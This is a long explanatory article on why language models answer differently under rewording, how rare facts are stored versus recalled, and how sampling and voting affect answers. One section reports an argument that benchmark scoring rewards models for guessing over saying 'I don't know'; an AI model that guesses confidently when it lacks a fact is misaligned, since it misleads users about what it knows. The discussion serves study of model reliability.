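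Liu and Chu also found that typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by replacing words with synonyms. They attribute this to the tokenizer, since typos break up familiar tokens and synonyms leave most of the prompt intact. The order agrees with *Brittlebench*, where typos lowered most models' scores more than paraphrases did.

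### Why the margin matters

Whether a shift in the logits changes the answer depends on how far apart the candidates were to begin with. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. If there are only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the softmax formula reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

where p is the probability of the correct answer and m is the margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewording lowers the margin by 0.5 in two different questions.

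| | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain question | 0.2 → −0.3 | 0.55 → 0.43 | Changes to the wrong one |
| Confident question | 4 → 3.5 | 0.98 → 0.97 | Stays correct |

The rewording has the same effect on the logits in both questions, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. For the first question, the odds fall from 1.22 to 0.74, so the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. For the second, they fall from 55 to 33, and the correct answer is still much more likely.

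At temperature zero, the model's answer to the first question goes from always right to always wrong, as in the Boardwalk example, and its answer to the second does not change.

Rewordings shift the margin by different amounts, and some raise it. Suppose the shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model would then switch to the wrong answer under about 34% of rewordings for a question with a margin of 0.2, about 2% for a margin of 1, and practically none for a margin of 4. A model can therefore be very sensitive to wording on a few questions and stable on the rest, even if rewording disturbs its logits equally on all of them.

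### Evidence that uncertain answers change more often

The most direct evidence comes from a French study by Yu and colleagues, who tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven kinds of task after removing apostrophes or accents or adding typos. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly in the original version into four groups by the difference in probability between the two leading options. In all six models, correct answers became wrong most often in the group with the smallest differences and much less often in the other groups, although Gemma 3 4B also had a noticeable share of such changes in the group with the second-smallest differences.

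Average accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, even with the heavier edits, so the average does not reflect how vulnerable the uncertain answers are. They are more vulnerable than confident answers partly because of arithmetic, since a small shift can only overturn a small lead. But the result also shows that these edits did not usually shift confident answers enough to overturn their larger leads.

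*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers, so a high value means the model is uncertain. Answers that changed under rewording had higher entropy than answers that did not in 82% of comparisons between the two. When the model left the most uncertain fifth of questions unanswered, the share of answers that changed fell from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%.

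Uncertainty explains only part of this sensitivity. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used the model's hidden states to predict, before it had produced any answer, which physics questions would be sensitive to their presentation. Given one sensitive and one stable question, the method ranked the sensitive one higher 76% of the time, compared with 65% for a method that used only the words of the prompt. Sensitive questions were often hard, but the 76% fell only to 74% when the researchers removed the part of the prediction that difficulty explained. Some questions that the model can answer are apparently still sensitive to wording.

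Some rewordings also produce wrong answers that look confident. Liang, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, describes SECA, a method his group presented at a conference in 2025. It searches for natural rewordings that make a model fail, and often finds slightly longer or more detailed versions of a question that lead to a confident wrong answer. So the margin can sometimes move a long way, but a search for the worst case doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would come across such a wording.

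Changes from wrong to right are common too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits to text, reports that swapping easily confused words in a set of science questions left accuracy almost unchanged, even though around fifty answers changed in each model, some of them from wrong to right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wordings

Training makes some wordings more probable than others, regardless of their meaning. In pretraining, the model gets far more practice with common phrases than with rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that these probabilities affect performance even on tasks where they should not matter. For example, GPT-4 was much better at decoding a simple cipher when the decoded text was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely one.

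*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows the same effect in multiple-choice questions, where a program scores each option by its log probability. In a question about ecological relationships, the correct answer was "mutualism", and one of the wrong options, "parasite-host", scored −4.2. Rewording this option as "parasitism" made it about 40 times as probable, raising its score to −0.5, above that of the correct answer. In another question, replacing "Talc is softer than diamonds" with "Diamond is harder than talc" raised the correct option's score from −18.5 to −10.5, the highest of the options.

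In one English test, such rewordings turned 149 right answers into wrong ones and 102 wrong answers into right ones. Some right answers on these benchmarks therefore come from wording that happened to be familiar to the model, rather than from knowledge. The effect may be smaller when a model writes out its own answer, because it can choose the wording. This effect is separate from how often the fact itself appears in the training data.

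If common wording helps, users could rephrase their prompts accordingly. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes choosing the paraphrase with the highest frequency, both for prompts and for training examples. It estimates the frequency of a sentence with K words as

sfreq(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

where f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of the individual words in any large collection of text. If two words occur 100 and 40 times per million, for instance, the score is √4000, or about 63. A pair with frequencies of 10 and 0.1 would score 1. The formula ignores the order of the words, so a natural sentence and a jumbled version of it get the same score. It would also favour replacing technical terms, such as Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs", with everyday ones.

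Frequency is probably not the only reason some wordings work better. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested particular kinds of rewording, such as changes to vocabulary or grammar, on 120 tasks with five models. Some kinds improved performance even after the study controlled for the prompt's length, the variety of its words and its closeness to training data.

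A model's internal representation of truth may also depend on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones based on the model's hidden states. The probes became less accurate when the researchers made superficial changes to how the statements were presented. This happened across several kinds of probe, model and dataset, even where the model usually answered correctly on a standard benchmark. The researchers conclude that the separation between true and false depends on how closely a statement resembles the training data.

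This could explain part of prompt sensitivity, since a model whose representation of a fact changes with the wording may also give different answers. But a probe shows only what a classifier can read from the hidden states. The model may use that information differently or use other information, and Haller and colleagues do not rule out further causes.

Other cues in the prompt can outweigh correct information the model has. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models to compare two quantities, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and also asked for each figure. The models' own figures gave the right answer considerably more often than their direct comparisons did.

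Of the three cues, the order in which the question named the two items had the largest effect. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position the model tended to favour. Models also tended to choose the better-known item and, to a lesser extent, items associated with words such as "longest". Models with about 32 billion parameters made more use of the figures, and step-by-step reasoning increased that use in models of all sizes.

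We can treat order as a bonus added to one of the logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's information about two rivers puts the Nile's logit 0.3 above the Danube's, and that the river named first gets a bonus of 0.5. If the Nile comes first, its margin is 0.8 and its probability is 0.69. If the Danube comes first, the Nile's margin is −0.2, its probability falls to 0.45, and the model gives the wrong answer at temperature zero.

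### Conflicting updates during training

Developers can try to make a model less sensitive to wording by training it on many phrasings of each task. Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to lower the penalty, and the training algorithm averages these gradients over a batch of examples. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, examined whether different phrasings produce conflicting adjustments. He used datasets with several templates each and calculated a separate gradient for each template.

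In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57.2% of the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of additional weights, the share was 63%. Conflicts were most frequent in the first layers. He suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt.

The templates conflict less than these figures suggest. Suppose a model has two weights, and two templates give the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). They conflict on half of the weights but agree on the one that matters most, so their average, (3, 0), is only 5% shorter than each gradient. In the thesis, the average gradient for Llama 3.2 1B was about a fifth shorter than the individual gradients, which pointed broadly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). For comparison, if the signs were random, five templates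 would conflict on about 94% of the weights.

Sadrieh also found that no template was best for every question. He calculated the gap between the best and worst template for each question, averaged these gaps, and compared the result with the gap between the best and worst template for the dataset as a whole:

interaction = 1 − (gap for the whole dataset / average gap for individual questions)

If one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question, the two gaps are equal and the interaction is 0. If a model answers one question correctly only with template A and another only with template B, the gap is 1 for each question but 0 when the two questions are taken together, so the interaction is 1.

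The ratio averaged 54%, ranging from 15% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to over 70% on some other tests. Sadrieh describes it as the share of variability for individual questions that comes from the interaction between template and question, but it is a ratio of gaps between extremes, whereas the figures from *Brittlebench* are shares of variance. A deployer who picks the template with the best average score will therefore often have the wrong one for a particular question.

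Training on many templates improved accuracy more clearly than stability. Sadrieh trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, scoring each answer by how closely it matched the reference text. The simplest approach, shuffling all the templates together, raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on a single template. In further tests on the two smallest models, adding templates also reduced the variation between wordings, but each new template tended to help less than the last.

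To reduce the conflicts, Sadrieh developed Prompt-TIES. It discards the smallest fifth of the entries in each gradient, finds the direction with the greater total strength for each weight, and averages only the entries that point in that direction. This and a related method roughly halved the variation for individual questions in the two smallest models, though Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy. They had no such advantage in the two 8B models. Across the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score in the two Llama models.

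Greater consistency does not always mean more correct answers. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent after ordinary training with many templates. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. Before, the model had failed that question only under some templates.

Training for a narrower purpose can achieve more. Targeted training reduced the share of predictions that the medical-image model changed under rewording from 74% to 13%. For typos, correcting the prompt before the model receives it may be enough. When Yu and colleagues ran their more heavily edited questions through a spelling and grammar checker, accuracy rose in all six models, by 0.21 to 0.92 percentage points.

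### Edits that should change the answer

A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would have no prompt sensitivity, but it would be useless. A model should respond to some very small edits because they change the meaning. In French, removing the accent from "où" (where) gives "ou" (or), and removing the apostrophe from "d'eux" (of them) gives "deux" (two). Yu and colleagues excluded such edits. Training or testing for consistency requires the same care, because a rewording that reverses a question should also reverse the answer.

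In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether models respond to changes that matter. They altered 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran each program the models wrote on the tests for the original problem. A program that passed had solved the original task and ignored the change.

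One set of alterations swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the programs the models then wrote failed the original tests, so nearly half still solved the old problem. The share that solved the new problem may be below 54%, since a program can also fail the original tests because of an unrelated mistake. The models had probably seen many solutions to these well-known problems in training, which would make the usual solution hard to displace. Versions of the models that reason before answering did no better.

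In another set, the researchers deleted more and more of the problem description. About 85% of programs still passed even after the largest deletions. Ismailov and Asanova say these removed 90% of the text, but elsewhere they describe removing a tenth of the remaining words in each of ten steps, which would leave about a third. Much of the information came from the name of the function the model had to write, which often described the task.

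When they replaced this name with a neutral word, the typical pass rate after the largest deletions fell to 65%. The rate after a decisive word was swapped also fell, from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the models now relied more on the altered description. Removing one familiar cue made them more sensitive both to missing text and to a real change in the task.

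## Why rare facts are recalled in one form and missed in another

When a model fails to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Apart from lucky guesses, rewording the question helps only if the fact is stored.

### Facts the model never stored

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. None of the dates was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

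They explain such errors by comparing two tasks: producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a long list of plausible statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training data and half false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort this list. It accepts each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

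err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements in the model's output, err_sort is the share of the list the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training data.

Both kinds of sorting mistake imply false output. If the model accepts a tenth of all false statements, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. If it rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training data, and δ is near zero, then about a tenth of its output must also be rejected statements. Little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The factor of 2 appears because a tenth of half the list is a twentieth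 of the whole.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model produced the accepted statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up could lower its penalty. A model with a small δ is well calibrated in this sense.

A person's name gives no clue to their birthday. If someone is missing from the training data, the model can't tell the true date from a false one and will sort about half of the list wrongly. The formula then gives an error rate close to 1.

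To estimate how often a model is asked about such a person, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that occur only once in the training data. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays, five for Einstein, three for another physicist and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement would be about somebody new. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will be about a birthday that is not in the training data.

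The singletons only indicate how many more people are missing. The model could memorise both obscure birthdays perfectly, so they are not necessarily the facts it gets wrong. The rate is calculated over statements rather than people, so it is 0.2 in the example even though two of the four people appear only once.

With N training statements and a singleton rate sr, the full bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

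and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and a δ of zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million statements and only 7.7% for a million. For the ten statements in the example, it is far below zero and so gives no information.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Mistakes in the data would probably raise the error rate. But many rare facts follow patterns that can help a model answer. A model that has learned Oasis came from Manchester can narrow down the venue of their first gig, even if the band and the venue never appear together in its training data.

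### Why models guess

The bound applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

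They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would fit a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 points for answering under the usual scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the proposed rule, so it does better to abstain.

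This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem, because a benchmark affects a model's behaviour only to the extent that developers train or select models to do well on it. But an incentive to guess would explain why a model so often gives a specific wrong answer when it lacks a fact. Guessing also makes failures harder to diagnose, because a wrong guess about an unknown fact looks the same as a failure to recall a known one.

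### The effect of model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, on which the OpenAlex index lists about 1.2 million works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, on which it lists 32. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 open-weight models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

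quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where S is the number of works on the topic and P is the number of parameters (the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the same curve that converts a margin into a probability. The table shows the scores that the formula predicts.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
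| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Compensating for a topic's rarity through size alone can require a very large model. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

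The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Part of the effect of rarity may come from the task, because a model asked to list ten works on a topic with only 32 must recall nearly a third of them or fall back on less relevant works. However, results for individual papers support the role of frequency. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model also recalled less cited papers.

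Smith and colleagues suggest that networks represent more concepts than they have independent directions for, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. Frequent concepts have a strong signal, and larger networks have less interference. If this is right, there may be no clear distinction between failing to store a fact and failing to recall it, since a rare fact can leave a trace too weak to distinguish from the interference. But the study used only one prompt template, so it can't show whether the model would have recalled a missing paper if prompted differently.

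### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In one, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact links a subject, which comes first in the Wikipedia text (here, the band), to an object, which comes later (Paterson). A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

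Each fact has ten tasks, written with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two test encoding, meaning whether the fact is stored in the model. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same text with a question in place of the last sentence. Four more test recall without this text. Two of these are direct questions and two are reverse questions, and each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in a more conversational style. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

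Each of 13 models answered every task eight times with thinking and eight times without, at a temperature of 1, which produced about 4.5 million answers. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The invented results below show the difference between encoding a fact and knowing it.

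| Task | Correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 3 of 8 | Fail |
| Question after the text | 7 of 8 | Pass |
| Direct, Wikipedia's wording | 8 of 8 | Pass |
| Direct, conversational | 7 of 8 | Pass |
| Reverse, Wikipedia's wording | 5 of 8 | Pass |
| Reverse, conversational | 4 of 8 | Fail |

The model passes one encoding task for this fact but falls one answer short of passing one of the recall questions, so it is classed as encoding the fact but not knowing it.

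The next table gives the actual results for five of the models, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

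The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model did not encode but got right with thinking. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but did not directly recall some of these, which made up 26% to 34% of all facts. The largest Gemma model encoded far more facts than the smallest, which lacked most of them, but it also had many more encoded facts that it could not recall.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the Wikipedia text, and the results were independent. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66% of them, even though its recall was no worse than its storage. This example overstates the problem, because real results for the same fact are not independent. Still, comparisons are most informative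 when they apply the same test to different facts, or to the same facts under different conditions.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of just over 21 points.

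They conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recall. Recall failures do account for most of the errors, but rarity still matters for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded 5.5% of rare facts, compared with 0.5% of popular ones. This is an elevenfold difference, but only five percentage points, because so few facts were missing altogether. The model failed to recall 36.7% of rare facts and 15.4% of popular ones, a 2.4-fold difference.

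These results are consistent with the singleton bound. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in their training data, and other websites repeat much of its content, so few of these facts are likely to have occurred only once.

### Reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues also compared direct and reverse questions. They cite a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on "A is B" statements often could not answer questions that started from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in the reverse direction.

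Of the facts the larger models did not know, they failed only on the reverse questions for 40% to 50%, and in both directions for another 15% to 30%. The models could therefore recall a large share of these facts, but only when asked in one direction.

The disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. A model might fail to produce "Love and Money" when asked which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, but still pick it from a list that also contained Deacon Blue. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but could not recall it in one of them.

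Another possible explanation is that the model learned the connection only in the direction found in the text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so it learns to get from "Love and Money" to "Paterson". A reverse question gives it "Paterson" and requires it to find the band's name among all possible names. When the options are listed, the band's name is already in the prompt, and the network can get from that name to "Paterson" in the direction it learned. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the model can use the connection, but not that it stored the connection in both directions.

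A user who suspects a reversal failure can ask where each of several Manchester bands played its first gig, instead of asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. This only works if Oasis, the answer, is already on their list.

### Why rephrasing made no overall difference

Calderon and colleagues argue that recall suffers when a question differs from the text in which the model learned the fact. If so, conversational questions should be harder than questions in Wikipedia's own words, but none of their 104 tests showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. The tests compared the two phrasings for direct and reverse questions, in open and multiple-choice form, for 13 models with and without thinking.

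These tests compare overall success rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change, as the figures on ambiguity showed. For example, if a model passed 200 of the 2,150 facts only in Wikipedia's wording and 200 others only in the conversational wording, the test would find no difference between the two. Calderon and colleagues do not report how many facts models passed in only one wording.

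Rare facts are probably more likely than popular ones to be recalled in one wording and missed in another. Training has strengthened the right answer only a few times, so its margin over the alternatives may be small, and a slight shift in the logits from rewording can put a different answer ahead. The shift may favor either the right answer or a wrong one, so gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

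The tests could also have missed a small overall effect. With 2,150 facts, a success rate near 80% and a correction for 104 tests, a single difference would have to be almost five points to be significant, assuming the tests treated the two phrasings as independent samples. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases lowered most models' scores by 1.2 points or less, and a drop that small would not have shown up here. Majority scoring also hides some changes, because a question that falls from eight correct answers to five still passes.

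Conversational phrasing did not cause a large, general loss of recall, so it can't account for the gaps between popular and rare facts or between direct and reverse questions. This result also counts against the idea that models recall these facts only in words close to the original. The direction of the question and the presence of the surrounding text seem to matter more. However, all the questions were clear and free of typos because Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact with an ambiguous question, so the result provides little evidence about badly written prompts.

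Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found something similar with a larger change of wording. Their questions either name a person or thing or identify it through clues. For example, they asked for the birth date of Mother Teresa, and also for the birth date of the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight leading models, the average difference between the two forms was 0.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.05 to 2.31. Four models did better with names and four with clues.

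### How thinking helps recall

Thinking had a much larger effect. In the models trained for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

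Some of this recovery is probably chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it will get more than half of eight answers right about 36% of the time. A fact that narrowly failed the first time might therefore pass the second time even without thinking. A few facts also went from known to unknown when thinking was on. But chance can't easily explain why rare and reversed facts gained more, or why thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded.

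This last difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. Thinking could also help a model work out an answer from related facts, for example by combining facts about Oasis's home city with facts about the city's clubs. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because their questions do not require several steps. They also rule out that thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. In the models trained to think, the answers became more consistently correct. In the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, the chance of at least one correct answer rose but consistency fell.

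Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and measured how often at least one of k answers was correct. If each answer has a probability p of being right, this measure, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of giving the correct answer on each try, it has a 63% chance of giving it at least once in 100 tries (its pass@100). A high pass@k therefore shows that the model can produce the answer, not that a user is likely to get it. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

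One reason is that more tokens let the network do more computation. In an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this text contains no information about the question, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On the harder set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched that of real thinking.

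The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k that came from thinking. They call the effect factual priming, meaning that related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve, much as recalling the names of other Manchester clubs might remind a person of the Boardwalk.

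The list could still contain the answer, as long as no statement linked it to the question. Part of the effect may therefore resemble the multiple-choice results, in which a model recognises a name it could not produce unaided.

Priming is risky because the model generates the facts itself and may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with access to a search engine, and found that thinking that contained false statements was substantially more likely to end in a false answer. In a simulation, they improved accuracy by preferring answers whose thinking contained only verified facts. This requires a search for each fact, so a deployer might prefer to search for the answer directly.

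Models may also recall facts better when instructed to reason first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It concludes that such models don't produce their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve this reasoning. The wording of the instructions can therefore affect recall even if the question stays the same.

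### Answers that never come out

Some stored facts are hard for a model to recall, even when it is asked many times. *Inside-Out* (2025), an earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues, compares the knowledge in a model's internal states with the knowledge in its answers. It uses the term "hidden knowledge" for the amount by which the first exceeds the second. In the most extreme cases, the internal measure indicated that the model knew an answer perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts.

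If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the correct answer, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in 1,000 attempts is only about 1%. Someone who repeated the question that many times would probably conclude that the model lacks the fact. A persistent error therefore does not prove that the knowledge is missing, and asking again may not correct it.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different context might bring out such answers, just as the Wikipedia text brought out facts that the bare question did not. But their encoding test shows that the model can produce the fact under some conditions, whereas a measure based on internal states, like the probes for true and false statements, does not.

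### Facts beyond Wikipedia

Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how often it appears in the training data. A person whose own page gets few views may be mentioned on thousands of others, and a popular page may contain obscure details. Calderon and colleagues expect a direct measure of frequency to show a stronger effect. Testing this would require the training documents, which the developers of the leading models don't publish.

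Their facts are also easier than many that users ask about. All come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, have a single answer and don't change over time. To run the encoding test, a researcher needs a text from which the model probably learned the fact. For a detail from a forum post or a local newspaper, the researcher may not know which text to use, and a failed completion might only mean that they chose the wrong one.

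Pan and colleagues went somewhat beyond Wikipedia by starting from web pages that a quality filter would normally exclude from training data. They looked for facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and counted how often a model gave both versions. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both for 52.4% of the 1,094 questions and only one for 45.3%. Models were more likely to give both when more pages in the collection supported the less common version.

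But Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources supported both answers, so even these facts are not especially obscure. None of this shows how well models store or recall a fact that appeared on a single web page, the case the singleton bound describes.

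## Why the same prompt can give different answers

A user who sends exactly the same question twice can get a right answer and then a wrong one. The most obvious cause is the random choice of tokens, but rounding in the arithmetic and changes to the service that runs the model can also cause this.

### Random sampling

If a model has a 0.8 probability of giving the right answer, it fails in one run in five on average. If ten people ask the same question, the chance that at least one gets a wrong answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

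One early token can greatly affect whether the answer is right. In the invented Boardwalk example, the chance of a right answer falls from 0.62 to 0.30 once the first token is "The".

Services usually limit the randomness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes top-p sampling, in which the system keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. For example, the four tokens that could follow "So long and thanks for" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would keep the first three, which add up to 0.92, and divide each by 0.92 so that they add up to 1. This prevents nonsense, but a plausible wrong answer such as "The Stone Roses" is too probable to be removed.

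Users can't always switch sampling off. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same behavior for Sonnet.

### Voting over several answers

A deployer can reduce random errors by running the same prompt several times and taking the most frequent final answer. Suppose only two answers are possible, the runs are independent, and each is right with probability p. With an odd number of runs n, the majority is right with probability

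P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are right. For three runs, this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Chance of a right answer in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, so each additional pair of runs makes it more likely to win the majority vote. With 101 runs, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run.

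When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer, Oasis, in 40% of runs and names four other bands in 15% each, Oasis will win a vote over enough runs, even though most runs are wrong. Voting therefore finds the model's most probable final answer, whether or not it is true.

The answer chosen by voting across samples can differ from the answer at temperature zero. In the reworded Boardwalk example, the temperature-zero answer was always "The Stone Roses". But across all continuations, Oasis had a probability of 0.58 and the Stone Roses 0.28, so voting would usually give the right answer, Oasis.

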